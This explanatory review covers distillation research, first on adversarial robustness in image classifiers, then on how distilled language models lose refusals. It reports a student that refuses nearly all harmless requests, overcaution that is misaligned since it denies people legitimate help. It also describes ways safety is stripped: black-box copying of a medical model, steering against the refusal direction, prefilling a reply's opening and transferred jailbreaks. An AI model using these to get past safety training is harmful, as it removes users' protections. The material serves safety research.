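A teacher's size is a poor guide to its student's robustness. The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers are the same size, but their students' robust accuracy ranges from 41.08% to 49.56%. The ResNet18 teacher has the same architecture as its student, but that student was less robust than a ResNet18 trained with TRADES. A teacher more than 16 times as large as its student gave one of the best results. The teacher's robustness is no better a guide. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between teacher and student accuracy under AutoAttack, calculated from the individual results, is about −0.2.

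In a later paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, the same two researchers removed the capacity gap by using a ResNet18 as both teacher and student. They trained the teacher adversarially for 200 epochs and kept two copies, one from the epoch with the highest robust test accuracy, usually between 100 and 120, and one from the end of training, when the network had overfitted. Each copy then taught a new ResNet18. The early copy reduced its student's robust overfitting, while the final copy made it worse. Since the two teachers had the same architecture and training data, the difference must come from their outputs.

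### Confident teachers and overfitted students

Lee and Chung measured how confident each teacher was with entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when a classifier gives one class a probability of 1. With ten classes, its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.3, when all of them are equally likely. For a photograph of a cat, a prediction of 99% cat and one of 50% cat are both correct, but with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes, the first has an entropy of 0.08 and the second has an entropy of 1.79.

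They attacked the student on training images and recorded the teacher's outputs on the attacked images. Teachers with poor students mostly gave outputs with very low entropy, while the entropy varied widely for teachers with good students. The next table shows four of these teachers. The "late drop" measures robust overfitting as the student's best test accuracy under 20-step PGD minus its accuracy at the end of training, in percentage points.

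| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Late drop | Student's variance | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 0.0059 | 0.981 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 0.0267 | 0.677 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 0.0834 | 0.199 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 0.3058 | 0.149 |

The variance column shows how much a student's answers under attack depend on which images it happened to train on. To estimate it, Lee and Chung split the training set into two random halves, distilled one student on each half, attacked both students on the same test images and compared their answers. They then repeated this with another split. The students' average loss under attack separates into two parts:

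$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat p)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{CE}(y,\bar p)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]$$

Here p̂ is one student's prediction on its attacked image, and p̄ is the geometric mean of the students' predictions, rescaled to sum to one. The first part is the error the students share, and the second is the variance. Suppose there are two classes and, on an attacked photograph of a cat, one student gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their average loss is 1.20. The mean prediction is 0.5 for each class, which has a loss of 0.69, and the variance is the remaining 0.51. If both students had given "cat" a probability of 0.9, the variance would be zero.

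High variance and overfitting occur together in the table, but a correlation across four teachers does not establish that one causes the other, and a student that memorises its training images would have both. Lee and Chung's experiment with the 64.20% teacher is better evidence that the teacher's answers are responsible. They mixed the true label into those answers in increasing proportions and changed nothing else. The student's variance and overfitting both rose steadily with the share of the true label. Mixing makes the targets more confident but also removes some of the teacher's information about the other classes, so the experiment does not show which change matters. The result fits the finding by Goldblum and colleagues that even a small label weight reduces a student's robustness.

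### Attacks that shift the teacher's answer

Lee and Chung trace the confidence itself to a mismatch between attacks on the student and attacks on the teacher. They compare the teacher's answers on three versions of each training image: the original, the version that an attack on the student produces (x + δ_S) and the version that an attack on the teacher produces (x + δ_T). They call the image a transferable adversarial sample if

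$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x+\delta_S)\,\big\|\,p_T(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x+\delta_S)\,\big\|\,p_T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

An image made by attacking the student counts as transferable if it brings the teacher's output closer to its output under a direct attack than to its output on the original image. For example, suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 on the original photograph and 0.60 when attacked directly. If the attack on the student lowers the teacher's probability to 0.70, the image is transferable, but if it lowers it only to 0.88, the image is not.

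Transferable attacks make the teacher less certain but, despite their name, seldom change its answer. Lee and Chung checked two teachers, which correctly classified 98.73% and 99.39% of the student's attacked training images.

For the 56.94% teacher, 98.1% of the training images were transferable, compared with 19.9% for the 73.71% teacher. Across the 15 teachers, the share of transferable images has a correlation of about 0.9 with the student's accuracy under AutoAttack, calculated from the individual results. It therefore predicts that accuracy far better than the teacher's own robustness does.

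It is doubtful that a low share causes the failure. RSLAD trains the student only on the teacher's answers to ordinary images, so the teacher's response to attacks on the student cannot harm the student directly. The share probably reflects some broader property of the teacher, such as its general confidence, that also shapes its answers to ordinary images. The share also depends on the student, since it rose along with the student's robustness when Lee and Chung strengthened the attacks in training. A high share may therefore partly result from successful distillation.

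Lee and Chung also tested directly whether the non-transferable images harm the student. After 90 epochs on the full training set with the 73.71% teacher, they divided the images into 4,839 transferable and 45,161 others, and continued training on only one group. The student reached 44.00% with the transferable images, 43.05% with the others and 44.42% with all of them. About a tenth of the images worked almost as well as the full set, which suggests that the rest were contributing little. But leaving out the supposedly harmful images did not improve the student, which Lee and Chung attribute to the smaller amount of data.

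### Giving less weight to confident answers

Lee and Chung's remedy, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), keeps every image but weights each one by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version. An image with an entropy of 0.08 therefore counts about a twentieth as much as one with 1.79. SAAD uses entropy as a proxy for transferability because testing transferability directly would require attacking the teacher on every image. The proxy is imperfect and correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one transferable and one other image about 77% of the time. Lee and Chung also derived a lower bound linking entropy to transferability, but they acknowledge that it is uninformative for very confident teachers, which are the ones that matter here.

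The table compares SAAD with AdaAD plus IGDM, the combination that SAAD builds on. The student is a ResNet18 unless the first column lists a different one.

| Dataset and student | Teacher | TRADES, no teacher | AdaAD with IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.38% | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 73.71% | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
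| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 63.38% | 46.50% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 31.30% | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

On CIFAR-10, teachers that had made students less robust added two to four points over TRADES when used with SAAD. With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD's weighting cut the student's drop late in training from 5.44 points to 0.93 and more than halved its variance. SAAD made almost no difference with a teacher that already suited the student (52.69% against 52.55% for the 57.71% teacher).

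Part of SAAD's gain comes from averaging the student's weights over the later epochs of training, a known way to reduce overfitting. When Lee and Chung added the same averaging to AdaAD with IGDM, the student of the 63.38% teacher rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. SAAD reached 50.35%, and the difference of about two points is a fairer measure of what the entropy weights add. A variant, SAAD-C, also trains the student on the teacher's answers to ordinary images, mainly where the entropy weights are low. With the same teacher, it raised natural accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points.

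Some teachers are still more useful than others under SAAD. With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD produced a student at 50.34%, which is less robust than the student plain RSLAD produced from the 56.94% teacher.

### Images that a small network cannot learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proposes that a student cannot learn to be as confident as its teacher because some training images are impossible for its architecture to learn robustly. To find these images, the researchers trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods (ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four teachers) and ten random seeds for each method. They tested every network at its best epoch by attacking the 50,000 training images with 10-step PGD. An image is robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it, and learnable if all 60 classified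 it correctly.

| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

(The paper gives the same two WideResNet-34-10 figures for CIFAR-100, so one pair is probably a copying error. The WideResNet-28-10 figures show the same trend in unlearnable images.)

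An image that 60 networks all fail to learn is hard for a reason other than chance, and the number of such images falls steeply as the architecture grows. But some of this drop may come from larger networks memorising training images instead of learning them robustly. WideResNet-34-10 left 2,608 images unlearned after ordinary adversarial training and 9,682 after distillation from the uncertain 56.94% teacher.

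The unlearnable set also depends on the attack budget. At a budget of 2/255, only 38 images were unlearnable for a ResNet18, and the choice of teacher hardly mattered, as the next table shows for ResNet18 students under attack.

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Student of the 56.94% teacher | Student of the 63.38% teacher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% | 0.7 |
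| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% | 6.6 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% | 11.0 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% | 13.6 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% | 12.8 |

This pattern could have another cause, since everything about robust training gets harder as the budget grows. Two experiments that changed the training set are more convincing. First, the researchers shuffled the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images and trained a ResNet18 adversarially. By the end, the network predicted the shuffled labels for almost all of those images, even under attack, and its test accuracy rose and fell as it had with the correct labels, so the correct labels had taught it nothing useful about other images. When they shuffled the labels of the same number of learnable images instead, test accuracy fell sharply.

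Second, they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images, both in ordinary adversarial training and in distillation from the 63.38% teacher. With the 56.94% teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and the student never reached full accuracy on its training images, apparently because it did not fit the unlearnable ones.

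### A model with two features

The same paper gives a mathematical explanation of why the teacher's confidence on these images matters. Its simplified model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each image consists of several patches, one containing the signal and the rest random noise. The signal is a feature **u** in learnable images, with its sign showing the class, and a different feature **v** in unlearnable images.

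The student is a two-layer network. Its score simplifies to a sum of cubes over its filters w_r and the patches x_p:

$$f(X)=\sum_r\sum_p \langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3$$

A positive score means class +1. Every filter in the student must be perpendicular to **v**, so the student cannot detect that feature. This constraint models a small architecture that cannot represent what a larger one can.

The two teachers are both robust, and both are very confident on learnable images. On unlearnable images, the "good" teacher, like the student, cannot detect **v** and gives each class a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher detects **v** and is very confident. The "bad" teacher is the more capable classifier and is bad only in that it suits this student less well.

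Let s be the student's score for the true class, σ(s) the probability it gives that class, and q the probability the teacher gives it. The distillation loss pushes s up or down in proportion to

$$q-\sigma(s)$$

On learnable images, q is almost 1 under both teachers. The student learns **u**, its score grows, and the push fades. On an unlearnable image, the signal patch adds nothing to the student's score, so s starts near zero and σ(s) near 0.5. The good teacher gives q = 0.5, so there is almost no push, but the bad teacher gives q almost 1, so the push starts near 0.5 and continues until the score has grown. Only the noise patches can raise the score, so training strengthens the filters' response to that image's random noise.

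That response to the memorised noise makes the student vulnerable on every other image. In the model, the noise in each pixel value is typically smaller than the attacker's budget, so an attacker can add something close to the memorised noise pattern, with its sign reversed, to a new image and outweigh the student's response to **u**.

The theorem makes this precise for long training on high-dimensional data:

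- With no unlearnable images, adversarial training without a teacher brings the robust test error close to zero. With only a few, the error is at least about one half, which is no better than guessing between two classes.
- With a few unlearnable images and the good teacher, the error is close to zero, even over a training time long enough for memorisation in the other cases.
- With the same images and the bad teacher, the error is at least about one half.

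The student learns **u** in all of these cases, so the failures come entirely from what else it learns. In the proof, the bad teacher's training signal is almost identical to that of hard labels, so distillation becomes ordinary adversarial training. Results for real networks closely match this. Lee and Chung used the 63.38% teacher to train ResNet18 students with ARD, IAD and RSLAD. The students had 40.79%, 40.70% and 40.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.85% for adversarial training without a teacher.

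Real networks also lose robustness in the way the theorem describes. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports that an adversarially trained ResNet18 classified about 10% of the test images correctly under PGD at its best epoch but not at its last. Without an attack, the final network still classified more than 95% of these images correctly, so it had kept the useful features but lost its margin against attack.

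The theorem proves less about real distillation than these matches might suggest. It assumes that unlearnable features exist, since the student cannot learn **v** by construction. The test error counts only learnable images, and the attacks in training change only the signal patch. The proof also needs the dimension of each patch to be at least roughly the square of the number of training images. The researchers' simulation, with 200 images and 100 dimensions, is far outside that range, although it showed the same contrast between the teachers. Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that confident teaching on features a student cannot use is enough to destroy the student's robustness. The evidence that this happens in ResNet18 comes from the experiments with shuffled and replaced images.

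### Testing a teacher before using it

This explanation suggests a practical test for choosing a teacher. A developer adversarially trains one reference network with the student's architecture and finds the training images it misclassifies under attack at its best epoch. The developer then attacks those images again using the reference network, runs each candidate teacher on the attacked images, and prefers the teacher whose predictions have the highest average entropy.

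Among the four teachers in the earlier table, those with higher entropy on unlearnable images produced more robust students. The entropy was 1.906 for the 56.94% teacher, 1.582 for the 64.20% teacher, 0.872 for the 73.71% teacher and 0.198 for the 63.38% teacher. Across 19 public models, the correlation between entropy and the student's robustness was above 0.9, whether the reference network was trained with ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. The teachers' natural and robust accuracies were poor predictors of the student's robustness.

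This is still a correlation. The paper compares the test, as a predictor, only with the teacher's natural and robust accuracy. A teacher that is uncertain on unlearnable images may be uncertain on most images, so its average entropy over the whole training set might predict the student's robustness just as well.

The researchers also tested whether the result depends on the distillation method. They used two teachers, one with an entropy of 0.059 and 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other with an entropy of 1.882 and 57.71% accuracy. The table gives the ResNet18 student's results averaged over five methods (ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM). The best-epoch column is the final PGD accuracy plus the late drop.

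| Teacher | AutoAttack, end of training | PGD, end of training | PGD, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (66.10%) | 40.68% | 42.46% | 49.7% |
| Uncertain (57.71%) | 50.59% | 54.97% | 55.5% |

The worst method with the uncertain teacher (48.66% under AutoAttack) beat the best method with the confident one (43.91%). So in this comparison, the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice among five distillation methods.

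Using each student's checkpoint from its best epoch (last column) shrinks the gap between the two students from 12.5 points to about 6. Overfitting late in training therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap, and early stopping does not remove the rest.

A developer who can choose among teachers should therefore test each one with the intended student, because rankings such as RobustBench measure only the teacher's own robustness. When an existing model is being converted into a successor, that model is usually the teacher, so the developer has no choice to make. The developer can still weight the training images by the teacher's entropy, average the student's weights and keep the best epoch, but has to measure the new model's robustness directly.

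## What happens to refusal and jailbreak resistance when a language model is distilled?

Ordinary distillation usually makes a language model more likely to answer harmful requests, even when its teacher refuses most of them. In published experiments, the share of harmful requests that the student answers fell by almost 7 percentage points at one extreme and rose by more than 50 at the other. Much of the damage seems to come from the training data rather than the teacher, because training on the same harmless data without a teacher often does as much damage.

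Language-model students also start from a different place than image classifiers. Most of the image students began untrained, so their robustness had to come from training. A language-model student is usually an existing chat model whose developer has already taught it to refuse, so distillation can take safety away as well as pass it on. Three measurements are easy to confuse here:

- **Refusal of plain requests:** how often the student declines harmful requests that nobody has disguised.
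- **Jailbreak resistance:** how often it still declines when an attacker has worded the request to get past its training.
- **Lost safety:** how much more often it complies than the same model did before distillation.

Wang warns that a student can keep its teacher's refusal style, or its overall safety score, and still lose jailbreak resistance. Most of the experiments below measure refusal of plain requests and lost safety. Few include jailbreaks, and none uses a hardened model as the teacher.

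### Training on harmless instructions

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues tested a very common case, where the teacher and student both start as chat models that refuse most harmful requests and the training data contain only harmless instructions. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion one, a 9-billion Gemma into a 2-billion one, and a 7-billion Qwen into a 3-billion one. The students trained on about 11,400 everyday questions and tasks. Half of the loss came from matching the teacher's probabilities at each token and half from matching reference answers (a label weight of 0.5).

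Chat models normally receive input in a chat template, a set of control markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Budathoki and colleagues trained some students with the template and others on plain text, and used the template in their main tests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from two benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, that each student answered. These requests did not include jailbreaks.

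| Student | Test | Before training | Fine-tuned with template, no teacher | Distilled with template | Distilled on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.18% | 22.50% | 39.75% | 29.81% |
| Llama, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 28.71% | 30.86% | 27.36% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.56% | 13.25% | 19.56% | 14.25% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 53.18% | 51.36% | 19.18% |
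| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.69% | 31.94% | 30.81% | 17.81% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 41.67% | 40.99% | 34.93% |

Every student distilled with the template became less safe, but distillation was often not the cause. In three of the six rows, fine-tuning on the reference answers without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation. Attack success against Gemma on SORRY-Bench, for example, more than tripled with distillation and was slightly higher still with fine-tuning.

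The main exception is Llama on HarmBench, where attack success was 17 points higher after distillation than after fine-tuning. This gap depends on the distillation objective. Reverse KL divergence swaps the teacher and student in the formula, so it mainly penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. With this objective, the Llama student's attack success was 26.63%, only four points above fine-tuning, and the Gemma student's on SORRY-Bench was 41.29%, 12 points below fine-tuning.

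The teachers may also have been less safe than the chat models they started as. The paper labels them as fine-tuned. On ordinary instructions, the Llama teacher scored 30.44 for overlap with reference answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 20.20 in its original form and 30.33 after fine-tuning on the same data with the template, so the teacher was probably a fine-tuned model of this kind. Such fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on the larger Gemma from 12.05% to 46.36% on SORRY-Bench. If a model like that taught the Gemma student, the teacher had already lost much of its tendency to refuse.

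### Is the student's template the main cause?

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template drives the loss. They tested this by giving the teacher and the student different formats, but the results only weakly support the conclusion.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 12.18% | 16.04% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 29.81% | 19.18% |
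| Plain text | Template | 11.44% | 16.90% |
| Template | Plain text | 13.44% | 18.33% |
| Template | Template | 39.75% | 51.36% |

Llama lost 1.3 points and Gemma 2.3 when only the student used the template. The losses were large when both the teacher and the student used it. Llama also lost almost 18 points when their formats matched without the template, so the match seems to matter more than the student's format alone.

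The third combination is also odd because half of that student's loss still came from the reference answers in the chat template, and training on those answers without a teacher had raised Gemma's attack success to 53.18%. A teacher given a different format therefore seems to have protected the student. It may have held the student close to its original behaviour or kept it from learning much at all. The comparison leaves out the students' scores on ordinary instructions, which would help to decide between these explanations.

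The paper suggests training on plain text and deploying with the template. This kept Gemma's and Qwen's refusals nearly intact in the tests above, but the same students complied more often with harmful requests sent as plain text. On SORRY-Bench, attack success in that format rose from 19.92% to 40.99% for Gemma, from 35.15% to 50.61% for Llama and from 44.92% to 57.65% for Qwen. The students also gained less from their training. Gemma's score on ordinary instructions rose from 22.35 to only 23.63, compared with 30.18 for the student distilled with the template. Mixing the two formats equally gave Gemma most of the improvement (29.60) but also most of the safety loss, with 38.94% attack success on SORRY-Bench.

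### A medical model's harmless answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, studied what someone could copy from a medical model through its public interface. They asked Meditron-7B ordinary medical questions and trained a student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on 25,000 of its answers. The training data was text only and deliberately included no refusals. The training cost about $12.

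On 50 handwritten harmful medical requests, a classifier judged 66% of the teacher's replies unsafe, 46% of the untrained Llama's and 86% of the student's. On 5,000 automatically generated requests, the rates were 48.88%, 47.66% and 65.28%, respectively. The second test is more reliable because it used a hundred times as many requests, and in it the student's rate was about 17 points higher than either of the other models'.

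Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill passes to the student while safety does not, but their own measurements make both claims doubtful. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the student's answers to harmless questions were less like the teacher's (0.42) than the untrained Llama's were (0.50). The teacher was also not very safe itself if 66% of its replies to the handwritten requests were unsafe. However, the paper also reports that the teacher failed to refuse only 14% of those requests, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

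The experiment does show that training on harmless answers eroded Llama's existing refusals, as training on harmless instructions did in the experiments with general chat models. A student trained on only 1,000 answers to questions from a single biomedical dataset gave unsafe replies to 68% of the handwritten requests, and one trained on more than 20,000 answers from another dataset gave unsafe replies to 84%.

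The paper also includes a jailbreak test, in which an automated search reworded 100 harmful requests until they worked on the teacher. All 100 then worked on the student. Without a corresponding rate for the untrained Llama, this result cannot show that distillation lowered the student's resistance.

### Copying refusals from a safer teacher

A developer who wants a safer student might leave out harmless data and train on refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent 28,190 unsafe prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its replies using LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

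The test was MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful requests in ten languages, some of which are rare in training data. Translating a request into a rare language is a mild form of jailbreak, because most safety training is in English. OpenAI's model answered 3.1% of the requests unsafely, lower than any student's rate before training. The table gives the students' rates.

| Student | Before training | Trained on all of o1-mini's replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
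|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |

Gemma's rise of 16.6 points is the largest. Its rate averaged 19.73% over five training runs, so the loss is real but slightly smaller than first reported. Qwen's smaller rise also held up across five runs. Llama's did not, since four runs gave rates between 11.68% and 13.94%, close to its starting rate. Rates also rose in larger students, from 3.17% to 11.6% for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and from 4.76% to 11.6% for Gemma 3 with 12 billion.

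A student can also appear safe partly because it fails to understand the prompt. In Swahili and Javanese, which were in the test but not in the training data, the share of Qwen's replies that were irrelevant or garbled fell by about ten percentage points after training, and the share that were unsafe rose by about as much.

### Boundary refusals

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to what they call boundary refusals, replies that are technically safe but discuss a dangerous topic in detail. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini described his motorways and employment policy and explained why they can't be separated from his crimes. Given the same question, the distilled Gemma listed his ideas that had appealed to Germans, including anti-Semitism. It had learned from the teacher to discuss the subject, but with little of the teacher's judgement.

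Another language model labelled 33.1% of the teacher's replies as boundary refusals, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither. When the students trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma's loss of safety shrank by more than half. This is the clearest evidence so far that ordinary distillation can improve refusal of harmful requests.

This does not prove that boundary refusals caused the damage, though, because the 9.7% labelled "neither" included replies that complied with the harmful request, and training on simple refusals alone removed those too. A few thousand such replies could do a lot of harm. The students also lost general ability. Llama's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 70.43% to 62.62% after training on all the replies and to 61.49% after training on simple refusals alone, so removing the other replies did not prevent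 the loss. Training only on refusals could easily make students refuse more harmless questions about sensitive topics, but the experiment did not measure this.

Zhang and colleagues cite a concurrent study that found, perhaps unexpectedly, about 50% more safety degradation when a student matches the teacher's full probabilities than when it copies the teacher's text.

### Can a weakened refusal pass through harmless text?

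In the experiments so far, the student lost refusals it already had. A teacher might also pass on its own lack of refusal, even through text unrelated to harmful requests. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can pick up a modified teacher's traits from unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakened tendency to refuse passes to the student this way.

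They weakened the teachers with a finding about how chat models represent refusal. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the space of these lists, now called the refusal direction. It is the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

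Here h̄ is the average activation over a set of harmful or harmless prompts. Adding a positive multiple of v to the activations as the model generates text makes it refuse more, and a negative multiple makes it refuse less. This is called steering, and it does not change the model's weights.

König and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from refusal by different amounts and had them answer about 1,000 harmless prompts at each setting. They then trained a student on each set of answers. The students seem to have been fresh copies of the same models. The test was 100 harmful requests, and the researchers expressed the result as a transfer ratio:

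$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{rate of a student of the unsteered teacher}}{\text{steered teacher's rate} - \text{unsteered teacher's rate}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's change reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did. The table leaves out the weakest setting, where the differences are too small to interpret.

| Steering | Llama teacher | Llama student | Transfer ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Transfer ratio |
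|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Qwen student lost refusals steadily as its teacher did. The Llama student lost almost none until its teacher answered nearly everything, and then lost a quarter to a third as much as the teacher had. The rates are rough because there were only 100 requests, but the Llama student's jump is clear. Its 95% confidence interval is 17.5% to 34.3% with the strongly steered teacher, compared with 0.6% to 7.0% with the unsteered one. The strongest Llama setting is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's replies to the test requests were garbled.

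In the first row, training on an unsteered teacher's harmless answers raised attack success by only one or two points, while harmless data did far more damage in the two earlier experiments. One likely reason is that an unsteered copy of the same model writes what the student would have written anyway, so training changes little. The student also trained on only about 1,000 examples here, compared with more than 11,000 in the experiments of Budathoki and colleagues.

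Some of the transfer may be less hidden than "subliminal" implies. A teacher steered away from refusal might also include fewer warnings in its answers to ordinary questions, and the student could learn this from the visible text. König and colleagues did not compare this teacher with one steered in a random direction. Steering may have disrupted the teacher's writing in general, which could explain part of the loss of refusal.

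They also tested only the loss of refusal, so it remains open whether a teacher that refuses more reliably would pass that on through harmless text. It may not if the student is built on a different base model from the teacher, because Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that subliminal learning may fail in that case.

### How distillation moves the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues computed the refusal direction for each student before and after distillation and compared the two with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the direction. The next table gives this gap after distillation as a percentage of the student's original gap, calculated from their figures, and the change in attack success in percentage points.

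| Student | Training format | Similarity to original direction | Gap that remains | Change, HarmBench | Change, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Template | 0.53 | 48% | +8.0 | +35.3 |
| Gemma | Plain text | 0.99 | 96% | +2.7 | +3.1 |
| Qwen | Template | 0.54 | 70% | +13.1 | +4.7 |
| Qwen | Plain text | 0.99 | 93% | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| Llama | Template | 0.75 | 91% | +27.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama | Plain text | 0.97 | 102% | +17.6 | +0.6 |

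For Gemma and Qwen, the students that became less safe were those whose refusal direction moved. But Llama's direction moved least under the template, while its attack success on HarmBench rose most, and the Llama student trained on plain text lost 17.6 points with its direction almost unchanged. Something other than this direction must have weakened Llama's refusals. The measurement may exaggerate the shift, because the harmless prompts came from the same collection as the students' training data.

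In a small test on 40 harmful requests, the researchers added the original refusal direction to the students trained on plain text. Attack success fell from 15% to 5% for Llama, from 7.5% to 0% for Gemma and from 12.5% to 0% for Qwen. Removing the direction from students trained with the template raised attack success from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. So the direction still influences refusal after distillation, although these results do not show that its movement caused the losses.

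### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Refusals may also be easy to lose because they depend on very little text. Qi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which researchers call shallow alignment. After those tokens, a model tends to continue as it began, whether it opened with an apology and a refusal or started to answer.

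In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) attacked 32 open models by writing the opening of the model's reply, which some public services allow. This multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average and raised one model's rate from 0.6% to 96.5%. Putting the same kind of text at the end of the user's prompt had little effect.

Shallow alignment would explain why training on harmless data damages refusal so much. None of the reference answers in such data begins with a refusal, so every example trains the student to start answering at the point where a refusal would otherwise begin. Budathoki and colleagues similarly suggest that training on harmless data in the chat template overwrites the link between the template's markers and refusal.

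It would also explain why copied refusals can be unreliable. Suppose the teacher refuses a request in 100 tokens, and the student predicts every token perfectly except the first, where it gives the refusal's opening word a probability of 0.5 and otherwise starts to answer. The loss on that token is ln 2, or 0.69, which averages to 0.007 per token over the reply. By this measure the student imitates its teacher almost perfectly, yet it may comply half of the time. The loss gives the first token the same weight as the others, although it is the one that matters for safety. Similarly, distilling image classifiers on clean inputs ignores directions that the training images do not contain.

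Boundary refusals make this worse because many of them open like ordinary answers. A student that learns to open this way relies on its own judgement for the rest of the reply, and a small student's judgement is worse than o1-mini's. Zhang and colleagues cite related work by Jain and colleagues, who found that safety training often adds only a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there. Later training can remove the wrapper, even if that training is unrelated to safety.

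### Students of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often distill them by training smaller models on this text. The best-known examples are the DeepSeek-R1 students, which DeepSeek built from Qwen and Llama models and released in 2025. In Li and colleagues' tests, these students were consistently less safe than the models they were built from and ranked among the three most vulnerable of the thirteen model families.

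This ranking is a closer measure of jailbreak resistance than most of the figures above. For each of five sets of harmful requests, some already containing jailbreaks, it uses the attack success rate under the most effective of several attacks, including some that write the opening of the model's reply.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if either the intermediate steps or the final answer is unsafe, so a reasoning student has more chances to be counted as unsafe than a model that answers directly. R1 was also not among the open models they tested, which leaves open the possibility that the students copied a teacher that was already unsafe.

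The three safest models in the study were all reasoning models, so the problem more likely comes from how the R1 students were trained than from reasoning itself. Li and colleagues conclude that developers need to make safety an explicit objective or constraint during distillation.

### Students that refuse too much

Distillation can also make a student refuse more than its teacher. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B with on-policy distillation, which trains on the student's own replies. The teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, while the student trained with one training objective refused nearly all of them.

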